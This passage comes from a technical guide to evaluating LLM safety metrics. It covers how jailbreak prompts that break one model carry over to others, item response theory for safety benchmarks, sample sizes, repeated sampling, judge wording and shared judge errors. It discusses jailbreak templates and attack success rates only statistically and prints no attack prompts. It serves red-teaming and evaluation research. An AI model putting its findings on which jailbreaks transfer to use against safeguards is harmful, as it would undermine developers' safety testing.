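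When error rates differ between models, the reply fails even for two labels. The "something real" may be a property of the model, such as its writing style, that is unrelated to which of its completions are harmful.

In the study by Beyer and colleagues, each success of plain prompting is a completion that two judges labelled harmful, so it does detect something real about that prompt. This doesn't help much, because at the illustrative success rates of 4% for plain prompting and 80% for the ensemble, plain prompting misses at least 95% of the prompts on which the ensemble succeeds.

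## Checking whether the prompts that break one model break another

A metric that scores only the prompt gives each prompt the same score in every model. If it has passed a test on individual prompts in one model, how well it works in a new one depends on whether the same prompts are dangerous there. A red-teamer with a list of prompts that broke an older model has the same problem. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak's success on a second model depends on how strongly it works on the first and on how similar the two models' internal representations are. The 150 models that Chang and colleagues trained allow a finer measurement because we know exactly what any two of them have in common.

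### What the 150 models share

A language model learns to predict text during pretraining, then learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests during post-training. Chang and colleagues started from 75 pretrained models with one billion parameters each, three for each of the 25 collections of text, which they call data recipes. The three models for each recipe differ only in their seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the text. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples.

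Any two of the resulting models share a pretraining run, only a data recipe, or neither. For every pair, Chang and colleagues correlated the two models' non-refusal rates across the 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Each rate comes from only 20 completions, so they corrected for sampling noise by dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities. In one recipe, models from the same run had a raw correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of about 0.945, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.930/0.945, or 0.984.

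| What the two models share | Pairs | Corrected correlation across prompts | Reliably broken prompts that carry over | Best template stays best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 75 | 0.984 | 75% | 67% |
| Data recipe only | 300 | 0.811 | 61% | 27% |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 59% | – |

Using a separate pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the training text lowers it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair rank in the same order in all 25 recipes. The lowest correlation for any pair from a shared run is 0.966, while the highest for any pair from separate runs is 0.863.

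The seed itself matters little. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, text and settings. Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and in a separate check the weights of runs repeated this way began to differ at the first training step. After safety training, models from the original run and the two repeats correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the figure for a new seed than to 0.984. A developer who retrains a model exactly the same way may therefore get one that breaks on somewhat different prompts.

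### How often a model breaks, and on which prompts

These correlations don't depend on how often each model breaks on average. Suppose Model X complies with three prompts 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, Model Y 30%, 50% and 70%, and Model Z 50%, 10% and 30%. X and Y correlate perfectly, although Y breaks more often. X and Z break equally often on average but have a correlation of −0.5.

The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance in how often the models break, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. The recipe makes little difference to which prompts break them, however. With a different automatic judge, the recipe's share of the variance falls from 49% to 23% and the run's rises from 32% to 49%, but the correlations across prompts stay in the same order.

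The prompts that break a model can identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues compared one model from each run with 75 other models, also one per run, and picked the one with the most similar pattern of non-refusals. It came from the right run every time, and still did 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. They identified the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run in 24 of 50 cases.

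Average rates are less stable than this fingerprint. A developer who compares two recipes by testing one model from each gets a different order from the six-model averages 23% of the time.

### Removing what all the models have in common

Any two models will agree to some extent, because some jailbreaks work on almost every model and almost every model refuses some requests. Chang and colleagues could estimate this common part on 1,212 of their prompts, each of which puts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 templates (reusable jailbreak texts). For each model, they estimated the strength of every template and how readily the model answers every request, and subtracted both from its non-refusal rates. For example, if a template and a request together predict a non-refusal rate of 60% and the actual rate is 80%, the remaining 20 points are specific to that pairing.

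Before the subtraction, the correlation on these prompts was 0.982 for models from the same run and 0.772 for models that share only a recipe, a gap of 0.210. Afterwards the correlations were 0.946 and 0.421, a gap of 0.525.

A simplified calculation shows why the gap widens. Suppose template and request strengths make up 60% of the variance and all models agree on them exactly. The overall correlation is then 0.6 plus 0.4 times the correlation of the remainders, which gives 0.98 for a shared run and 0.77 for a shared recipe, close to the real figures. The common part adds the same 0.6 to both, so the gap in the remainders appears at only 0.4 of its size. (The 60% is chosen to fit, and real models don't agree exactly on template strengths.)

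A metric that detects strong templates and readily answered requests should therefore carry over fairly well to a new model. A metric that predicts which pairings of template and request are unusually dangerous in one model may lose much of its predictive power on another, even one trained on the same text. An ordinary correlation within one model mixes these two kinds of predictive power, but a regression with separate terms for prompts can help separate them.

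The remainders also help explain why the best template changes so often between models. Each template's success rate covers only 5 to 24 prompts, too few for the effects of particular pairings to average out. The template that works best on one model also works best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. When one template leads another by 10 to 20 points on one model, it falls behind on the other model in 25% of comparisons between runs and 2% within a run. Still, 27% is much better than the 1% expected from picking one of the 91 templates at random.

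### Reusing one model's results on another

Here, a prompt counts as reliably broken if the model complies at least nine times in ten. About 22% of the prompts meet this standard in an average model. If a red-teamer uses one model's list of reliably broken prompts to flag prompts for a model with a different run and recipe, 59% of the flags are correct, compared with 22% for random flagging. The list misses 41% of the new model's reliably broken prompts and wrongly flags about 11% of the prompts that aren't reliably broken in that model.

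Most of the errors are differences of degree. Only 0.4% of prompts break one model at least 90% of the time but break another, from a different pretraining run and recipe, at most 10% of the time. On the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, models with a different run and recipe complied 92% as often as that model did. But only about 0.5% of prompts reliably broke all 75 models in a set with one from each pretraining run.

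Combining the results of several older models gives a better list. If every pair of models correlates at r and their rates vary equally, the average rates of K models correlate with those of a new model at

r√K / √(1 + (K − 1)r).

With r at 0.779, the correlation between the older models' average results and the new model's is 0.78 for one older model and 0.86 for five. Adding more older models cannot raise it above √0.779, or about 0.88. The remaining variation across prompts is specific to the new model, and the red-teamer can find it only by testing that model.

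The uncertainty is larger for a metric because two correlations don't determine a third. Suppose a prompt-only metric correlates at q with non-refusal in the old model, and the two models' non-refusal rates correlate at r over the same prompts. The metric's correlation with non-refusal in the new model must then lie between qr − √((1 − q²)(1 − r²)) and qr + √((1 − q²)(1 − r²)). The table shows this range for an invented metric with a q of 0.5, using the study's correlations between models.

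| Correlation between the two models' rates | Possible range for the metric in the new model |
|---|---|
| 0.984 (same run) | 0.34 to 0.65 |
| 0.811 (same recipe, new run) | −0.10 to 0.91 |
| 0.779 (new run and recipe) | −0.15 to 0.93 |

If the metric has no connection with the new model beyond what the old model's rates explain, its correlation in the new model is qr, or 0.39 in the last row. But testing the metric on the old model doesn't show whether this condition holds. With r at 0.779, the correlation in the new model is certain to be positive only if q is above 0.63.

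### When the safety training changes

All the models so far had the same safety training. Chang and colleagues also trained three of the pretrained models with different safety examples, taken from public sources. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety examples correlated at only 0.558, lower than the 0.811 for models from separate runs with the same safety training. The finding that the pretraining run matters most therefore holds only when the safety training is fixed.

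Nearly all of the drop came from jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak collection, where the correlation was 0.390. It was 0.821 on the prompts built from templates. This may be because the original safety examples included training prompts from WildJailbreak and the replacements did not. A metric's owner should therefore be especially careful with prompts that resemble one model's safety training but not the other's.

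Models from different companies usually differ in both pretraining and safety training, so 0.779 may be too high for them. On average, the 150 models correlated at only 0.636 with OLMo 2 1B, a released model of the same size with similar post-training but different pretraining.

The models are also very small by current standards. The advantage of a shared run appears at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, but it doesn't change steadily with size, so we can't use these results to estimate it for a much larger model. The judge also labelled 55% of completions as non-refusals in a sample where people found only 30%. On four models whose completions were labelled by people, a shared run still raised the correlation by 0.156, with an interval of 0.036 to 0.294. But if the judge mislabels refusals of the same prompts in every model, it could make all the models look more alike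 than they are.

### One number for each model

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, starts from a stronger assumption about what models share. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's overall level of safety and b is the prompt's difficulty. A model whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of responding safely. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply the prompt separates models on either side of that point. If b is 0 and a is 2, models with θ of −1 and 1 respond safely 12% and 88% of the time. If a is 0.5, they respond safely 38% and 62% of the time.

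This formula gives two models with the same θ the same probability of a safe response on any given prompt. It has no term for a weakness specific to one model on one prompt, such as the remainders that differ between pretraining runs.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the formula to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. They estimated a separate θ for each model on each benchmark and then looked for a smaller number of factors that could explain the eight values. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. They call the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. (Some statistical criteria favoured two factors, so the exact number is uncertain.)

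Strictness also shows why a single average can mislead. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). The 77% describes how models differ in their eight overall results, not how well three numbers predict what happens on individual prompts.

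### Ranking models with ten prompts

The formula also shows how to rank models using very few prompts. The information that a prompt gives about a model's θ is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the probability of a safe response. A prompt with a at 2 and P at 0.5 has an information of 1. If P is 0.98, the information falls to 0.08, because the tester already knows what will probably happen. If P is 0.5 but a is only 0.5, it is 0.06, so 16 such prompts are worth one of the first kind.

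An adaptive test sends the most informative prompt for the current estimate of θ, updates the estimate from the response, and repeats. The standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so ten prompts with an information of 1 each give a standard error of 0.32. If θ has a standard deviation of 1 across models, the reliability is about 0.91. Averaging would take about 240 prompts to reach that reliability in the earlier example, where 4% of the variance lay between models.

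Real benchmarks can be shortened this much. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the method on models they had not used to estimate a and b. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, rankings from about ten adaptively chosen prompts correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. Those prompts also gave estimates of the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts did.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, got a rank correlation of 0.91 on AIR-Bench 2024 with 6 prompts chosen from its 5,694, compared with 0.73 for 6 random ones. But on HarmBench, 17 random prompts did as well as 17 chosen ones, and on SafetyBench it took fewer random prompts than chosen ones to reach a correlation of 0.90. The method also saves work only after dozens of other models have answered the whole benchmark, because the tester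 needs their responses to estimate a and b.

A test of six prompts leaves 5,688 unsent, and the new model could comply with any number of those without changing its result. The method also skips some of the prompts that matter most to a red-teamer. If a prompt breaks every model, P is close to 0 for all of them, so the prompt's information is also close to 0. Before fitting the formula, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which all the models had the same result. This is sensible for ranking models but would be a serious mistake when looking for weaknesses.

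The formula gives a probability for every unsent prompt, so a short test provides some information about them. But it gives the same probabilities to any two models with the same θ, even though they can behave differently. Among 8,911 pairs of models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 whose models a 40-prompt test couldn't distinguish on any of the eight benchmarks. The median pair among these 41 still differed on 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total.

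Some of this disagreement is chance, since even identical models can respond differently to the same prompt. The amount due to chance depends on the benchmark and its judge. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from the same models again, the median model's result changed on 2.8% of prompts in one benchmark and 25% in another, whose judge is sensitive to small changes in wording. The low figure suggests that many differences between matched models persist across repeated runs, at least on some benchmarks.

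Spagliardi and colleagues warn that a and b describe a prompt only in relation to the models used to estimate them. The same prompt could have a different difficulty if it were estimated with a different set of models, and a prompt that separates today's models well may be of little use for testing the next ones.

### An audit of HELM Safety

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used results for 81 models from Stanford's HELM Safety to check whether a single θ is enough for HarmBench. As in the earlier comparison of six models, HarmBench was the only one of the four relevant datasets that still separated the models well. Its average pass rate was 67%, compared with 92% to 94% for the other three.

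Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several versions of the formula to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the hidden ones. The best version with one θ per model gave the actual results a typical probability of 72%. A version with separate θs for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text reached 77%. Models' θs for direct and scenario requests correlated at 0.785, but the copyright θ correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorized, which has little to do with its willingness to help with something dangerous. However, even without the copyright prompts, two θs still predicted slightly better than one.

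They also tested whether a prompt is equally difficult for different developers' models. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall θ, 13 of 398 prompts differed in difficulty between the developers. When they matched models separately on each of the three types of request, only one prompt did. Combining the types in one score can produce such differences. If two models have the same overall θ but one is better at refusing copyright requests, the other must be better at another type, so some prompts will be easier for one model and some for the other.

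This doesn't rule out real differences between the developers. The separate θs come from the same prompts used in the test, so they can absorb such differences. The comparison also includes only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, many of them closely related.

Copyright prompts make up a quarter of HarmBench. Part of a metric's agreement with HarmBench rankings could therefore come from how well models remember copyrighted text. Someone who wants to use the metric to find dangerous requests should leave the copyright prompts out of the comparison.

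## Choosing models, prompts and repeated samples for a test at both levels

A single test can check whether a metric ranks models correctly and whether it detects harmful completions. Checking the ranking requires many models, and checking detection requires many harmful completions, so a test with thousands of results can still be too small for one of these purposes.

### The steps in order

1. State the intended use. Before choosing a judge or any prompts, write down what counts as harm, which requests matter and what an attacker can do, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. They reviewed ten prompts about political activities that an earlier study had treated as harmful under OpenAI's policy. Complying would clearly break the policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.
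2. Choose the models. Include the ones that the user will have to choose between, and others that are about equally safe. Take them from several developers, because close relatives add little information.
3. Give every model the same prompts, with the same standing instructions and sampling settings.
4. Draw several completions per prompt, at the temperature that users will get. (Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words. At 0, the model takes the likeliest word each time.)
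5. Store the text, metric score and label of every completion, along with the model version, the sampling settings and the judge's instructions. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments for one case study because the stored results of earlier ones weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.
6. Hold out models and prompts separately, by setting some of each aside before tuning the metric.

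Suppose a developer has 40 models and 600 prompts, and tunes the metric on 30 models and 450 prompts. Sending the other 150 prompts to those 30 models tests whether the metric can find new dangers in a known model. Sending the 450 tuning prompts to the ten remaining models tests whether the metric works on a new model. A buyer who will send new prompts to a new model needs the results for the 150 new prompts on the ten new models. Splitting the completions at random would put every model and every prompt in both the tuning and test sets, so it would not test the metric on new models or new prompts.

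A detector can score much lower on models it wasn't fitted to. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a detector fitted to Gemma scored 0.970 on Gemma and 0.544 on Qwen. One fitted to Llama scored 1.000 on Llama and about 0.7 on each of three other models.

Prompts with the same intent should stay on the same side of the train/test split, and so should models from the same pretraining run. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) grouped prompts by intent, so they never tested a predictor on a rewording of a prompt it had learned from.

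### How many models and how many harmful completions

Extra prompts make each model's average more precise, but they don't increase the number of models. With eight models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.87 is 0.43 to 0.98, even with a million prompts per model.

For detection, the scarce item is the harmful completion. If a model's harm rate is 1%, then 300 completions will include about three harmful ones. Suppose the metric flags all three. A metric whose true recall is R catches n independent harmful completions out of n with probability Rⁿ. The lower end of the 95% interval is the value of R that makes this probability 2.5%:

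R = 0.025^(1/n)

If a metric catches all of three harmful completions, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate has a lower limit of 29%, so the metric could still miss most harmful completions. If it catches 60 out of 60, the lower limit is 94%.

| Harmful completions | Total needed at a 1% harm rate | Lower limit if the metric catches all | Lower limit if it catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
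| 3 | 300 | 29% | – |
| 10 | 1,000 | 69% | 55% |
| 30 | 3,000 | 88% | 73% |
| 60 | 6,000 | 94% | 79% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 96% | 82% |

The same 300 completions give a much more precise estimate of the false positive rate, because 297 of them are harmless. If the metric flags six of those, the interval for that rate is roughly 1% to 4%.

These limits assume independent cases. If all 60 harmful completions come from three prompts, and the metric catches either all or none of the completions to any one prompt, the tester has only three independent cases and the lower limit is 29% again. A report on recall should therefore give the number of different prompts behind the harmful completions.

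Adding models doesn't solve the problem either. Thirty-six models with three harmful completions each provide 108 harmful completions. If the metric detected 105 of them but missed all three from the model an operator plans to use, its pooled recall would still be 97%.

### Enriching the sample with likely failures

Few testers can pay people to label 6,000 completions to find 60 harmful ones. Enriched sampling reduces the work by selecting a larger share of the likely harmful completions for labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes such a system for online content. A risk score, which never serves as a label, determines each item's probability of selection for review, and each reviewed item is weighted by 1 divided by that probability.

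Suppose a model has produced 100,000 completions, of which 1,000 are harmful. A simple classifier puts 5,000 completions, including 800 of the harmful ones, in a high-risk group. The tester labels 500 completions from that group and 500 from the rest.

| Invented data | Completions | Labelled | Harmful among those labelled | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | 5,000 | 500 | 80 | 10 |
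| Low-risk group | 95,000 | 500 | 1 | 190 |

A random sample of 1,000 would have contained about ten harmful completions, and this one contains 81. The weighted estimate is 80 × 10 + 1 × 190 = 990 harmful completions, close to the true 1,000.

Recall needs the same weights. If the metric catches 76 of the 80 harmful completions in the high-risk group and misses the only one in the low-risk group, its unweighted recall is 76/81, or 94%, but its weighted recall is 760/990, or 77%. If it had also caught the low-risk completion, its weighted recall would have been 96%. To measure how much precision is lost to unequal weights, statisticians divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here, the 81 harmful completions give about as much precision as 22 equally weighted ones, which is still twice as many as random sampling would have found.

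*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) recommends dividing the items into groups and sampling likely failures more often within each group. The groups limit the damage when the risk score is badly calibrated.

Every completion must have some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a kind of failure that the tester never samples. The risk score should also come from something other than the metric under test. If a tester labels only completions that the metric scores highly, the harmful completions that the metric misses never enter the sample, and its recall looks perfect.

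### How many completions per prompt

A prompt with a 20% harm rate has a 51% chance (0.8³) of producing no harmful completion in three tries. A tester needs 14 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful completion, or 299 tries if the prompt's harm rate is 1%.

For estimating only a model's average harm rate, new prompts are more useful than the same number of repeated completions. In the first invented table, Model C's results had a variance of 0.065 between prompts and 0.185 among completions to the same prompt, so the average has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 prompts answered once and 2.9 points with 100 prompts answered ten times. But repeats raise the reliability of a single prompt's estimated harm rate, from 0.26 with one completion to 0.78 with ten. A test of a completion filter also needs both harmful and harmless completions to the same prompt,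 which only repeats can supply.

Testing a prompt with only a few completions can miss failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, tested four models with three completions per prompt at temperature 0 and found no failure in 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs. Failures here include incoherent text and responses that don't clearly refuse. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, drew 100 completions at the same temperature for each of 90 prompts. Every model had fewer prompts without a failure than it had with three completions, and estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20 to 50 completions.

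Broadwater also concludes that shallow tests understate how often models fail on average, but sampling depth alone wouldn't cause this, because an average over three completions per prompt has the same expected value as one over 100. Gemma 3n scored 0.978 in the shallow test, where a safe completion scores 1 and an unclear refusal scores 0.5. Its labels from the deep test would average about 0.88 on the same scale. Depth can't account for a gap this large, so the two runs or their scoring probably differed in some other way.

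Broadwater and Broadwater made a cleaner comparison by testing two models on all 5,694 prompts of AIR-Bench 2024 in two separate runs, one with five completions per prompt and the other with 150.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, 5 completions per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Harm rate, 150 completions per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 | 771 | 84 |
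| Prompts with a failure in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts clean in 5 that failed in 150 | 790 of 4,923 (16%) | 214 of 5,610 (4%) |

Five completions per prompt were enough to estimate the average, but they missed at least half of the prompts that could fail. If a tester labels a prompt safe because all five completions were clean, a metric that correctly flags one of those 790 Qwen prompts will be counted as producing a false positive.

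Drawing many samples per prompt also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels one in a thousand harmless completions as harmful, and these errors are spread evenly across prompts, 14% of safe prompts will show at least one failure in 150 samples. Gemma's figure of 4% rules out an evenly spread error rate that high, but not errors concentrated on a few prompts.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that the attack success rate under repeated sampling can depend heavily on the judge. They sent 50 harmful requests 100 times each to Llama 2 7B, without any jailbreak. The attack success rate was 100% with a judge that only looks for refusal phrases and 50% with a language-model judge. With one completion per request, it was 0% with both judges. Some of the repeated completions were incoherent or unrelated to the request,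 and a search for refusal phrases counts those as successes.

The right number of completions also depends on the temperature and on what the tester wants to know. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on four models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. On Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single completion matched the label from many samples 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one completion at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at high ones, and ten when combining temperatures. Those numbers suit a tester who wants a prompt's usual label, but they are too low for finding rare failures, because a prompt with a 20% harm rate still has "refused" as its usual label.

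Testers can sometimes predict the results of very many tries from a smaller number. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by modelling how the chance of success varies between prompts. Using 100 tries per request, its method predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points.

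### Putting extra completions where they help

Drawing 150 completions for every AIR-Bench prompt takes over 850,000 completions per model. Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether the results from five completions could help identify which prompts to sample further. They trained a classifier to predict failures from a prompt's text, then used it to rank the prompts that had not failed in those five completions. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random tenth. For Qwen, the simpler method of choosing the clean prompts most similar to known failures found 24%. Most hidden failures in both models were outside the top tenth, so a low predicted risk does not show that a prompt is safe.

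Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, choose the next prompt after every completion. Suppose a tester wants to count the prompts with a harm rate above 10%. The method starts with a probability distribution for each prompt's harm rate. If that distribution treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after r harmful completions out of n it becomes a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + r and 1 + n − r. If γ is the resulting probability that the prompt's harm rate is above 10%, the prompt adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count.

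| Results so far (invented) | γ | γ(1 − γ) | Expected reduction from one more completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 harmful of 10 | 0.31 | 0.215 | 0.0108 |
| 0 harmful of 30 | 0.04 | 0.037 | 0.0005 |
| 5 harmful of 10 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

The tester samples the next completion from the first prompt, where it should remove the most uncertainty. The third prompt's harm rate is very uncertain, but the tester already knows it is above 10%.

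On two benchmarks for AI agents, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than cycling through all the tasks. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, it saved almost nothing when the aim was to count the prompts that GPT-4o-mini refuses more than 95% of the time. The model refused most prompts nearly every time, and it takes many completions to confirm that each prompt's refusal rate is above such a high threshold. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the saving was 54% to 84%.

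Running the method separately on each model would break the crossed design, because different models would get extra completions on different prompts. To compare two models, Kher and colleagues add the two models' expected reductions and send the chosen prompt to both. In a simulation with a very small budget, this identified the better model in 84% of runs, compared with 73% for cycling through the prompts. To calculate an average harm rate afterward, a tester should compute the rate for each prompt and then average those rates, so that heavily sampled prompts don't count extra.

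### Judge wording

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to label the same set of completions, which came from six models answering the 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's harm rate was 13.3% with one version and 37.5% with another. Changing only the surface wording could shift the harm rate by 20.1 percentage points.

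Rankings were steadier, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.89 between versions. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2 consistently ranked at opposite ends, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were close competitors, swapped places between versions in 84% of resampled datasets. Copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording is most accurate.

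A tester should fix the judge model and the exact wording of its instructions before the test, then relabel a sample using a second wording. If the metric's apparent accuracy changes with the wording, the report should give the range of results.

### Errors that the metric and the judge share

Random mistakes by the judge usually make a good metric look worse. Mistakes that the judge and the metric share can make the metric look better, so that it appears to detect something when it doesn't.

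Suppose 100 of 1,000 completions are harmful, and the metric flags the 200 that contain alarming words. Only 20 of these are harmful, so the metric does no better than random flagging. The judge labels 90% of harmful completions correctly, but alarming words also cause it to label half of the harmless completions that contain them as harmful.

| Invented data | Completions | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|
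| Metric flags, judge labels harmful | 108 | 18 |
| Metric flags, judge labels harmless | 92 | 2 |
| Metric doesn't flag, judge labels harmful | 72 | 72 |
| Metric doesn't flag, judge labels harmless | 728 | 8 |

Against the judge's labels, the metric has a recall of 60% (108/180) and a precision of 54%, but its true recall is 20% and its true precision is 10%. The risk of this overestimate is greatest when the metric and the judge are built on the same model or trained on the same labels.

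People can find these errors by labelling a sample from all four groups and weighting the results by group size. Checking only the 164 cases where the metric and the judge disagree would make the judge look misleadingly good. It is right in 162 of them, but this check would miss all 90 of the shared errors, which are in the first group.

Annotators should not know which model wrote a completion or how the metric and the judge scored it. *SARSteer* (2025) reports an audit of 500 responses in which annotators couldn't see the model, the defence in use or the judge's label. The judge had raised 43 false alarms and missed three unsafe responses. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) checked 855 pairs of responses and also found more false alarms than misses, with recall of at least 0.95 but precision between 0.50 and 0.69. Error rates for one model may not hold for another, so the audit needs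 enough completions from each model in the test.

Human labels also contain errors. Epping and Caplin (2026) report in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that people miss more positives when positives are rare. In their experiment on a medical labelling platform, giving labellers feedback on a balanced mix of positive and negative examples reduced the misses. An audit of mostly harmless completions could use the same kind of feedback. It should also allow an "unclear" label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, two raters labelled 240 responses, chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed. After the raters resolved their own disagreements, 108 responses were still ambiguous or partial.

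A tester can use the audit's error rates to correct the judge's results instead of discarding them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's recall and false positive rate in the estimate of how often a model fails, and allows both rates to differ between kinds of output. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) extends the correction to errors in the human labels, provided that human errors and the judge's errors are independent given the true label. If alarming words mislead both the annotators and the judge, their errors are not independent and the correction will be wrong.

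## Fitting a multilevel regression and reading its coefficients

When every model answers the same prompts several times, a single regression can measure both how well a metric ranks models and how well it identifies the dangerous prompts for each model. The regression predicts the harm label of each completion using one term for the model's average score and another for how far its score on the prompt differs from that average.

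### Adding the terms one at a time

Let h be the probability that model m's completion to prompt p is harmful. A sum of terms could fall below 0 or above 1, so the regression predicts the log-odds of harm, ln(h/(1 − h)), which can take any value. At a harm rate of 5%, the log-odds are ln(1/19), or −2.94. The function that connects the sum to the probability is called the link. Ly, Christensen and colleagues explain how to fit regressions with such links using lme4, a free package for the statistical language R, in *Fitting generalized linear mixed-effects models using lme4*.

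The first term is the model's average score, S̄_m, minus the overall average, S̄. Its coefficient, β_B, is positive if models with higher average scores produce more harm. A test that only ranks models gives evidence about this coefficient alone.

The next term is the model's score on the prompt, S_mp, minus the model's average score. Its coefficient, β_W, is positive if, within a model, prompts with higher scores tend to be more harmful.

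The last three terms are random terms, which are adjustments that the regression assumes to follow a bell curve around zero:

- u_m is how much more harm model m produces than its average score predicts.
- v_p is how much more harm prompt p produces, across all models, than the scores predict.
- w_mp is how much more harm model m produces on prompt p than everything else in the equation predicts.

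The full equation is

ln(h/(1 − h)) = β₀ + β_B·(S̄_m − S̄) + β_W·(S_mp − S̄_m) + u_m + v_p + w_mp

Without u_m, the regression would treat thousands of completions from ten models as independent evidence about β_B, and its margin of error would be far too small. Leaving out the prompt term can instead make the margin of error too large. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on the same 1,497 multiple-choice questions. With a random term only for the subject of the question, the standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a term for the individual question reduced it to 0.0130, because the regression could then account for questions that are hard for all the models.

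Estimating the pairing term, w_mp, requires repeated completions from the same model on the same prompt. With one completion per pair, a surprising result could be a lasting weakness or just chance. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* with results for AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools). Few of their results repeated the same combination, so they had to treat the two sources of variation as one.

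The standard deviations of the random terms are also in log-odds. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports a regression for whether an attack succeeds, with a standard deviation of 1.92 between prompts and 0.66 between participants. If an attack with an average prompt and participant succeeds 5% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation more dangerous raises that to 26%, while a participant one standard deviation above average raises it to 9%. The regression doesn't include a metric. Adding the scores of a metric that identifies dangerous prompts well should reduce the standard deviation between prompts.

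### Why the score needs centring

Subtracting the model's average from each score is called centring. An analyst who skips it might use a single term, β·S_mp. Each score is its model's average plus a deviation, so this term forces both parts to share one coefficient, and the estimate of β is a mixture of β_B and β_W.

The mixture is easy to calculate for a straight-line regression of harm rates on scores with no random terms. By the covariance split, the single slope is the slope between models times I_S, the share of the variance in scores that lies between models, plus the slope within models times 1 − I_S. Take the version of the first invented table in which each model's highest scores went to its least harmful prompts. Harm rises by 1.26 percentage points per score point between models and falls by 7.8 within them. Since I_S is 0.97, the single slope is

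0.97 × 1.26 − 0.03 × 7.8 = 0.99.

An analyst would report that harm rises by about one percentage point for each extra score point, although harm falls steeply as the score rises in all three models.

Adding the random term u_m changes the weights in this mixture but doesn't separate the two slopes. As the number of prompts per model grows, the single slope moves towards the within-model slope. The same metric can therefore have a different slope in a test with many prompts than in a test with few.

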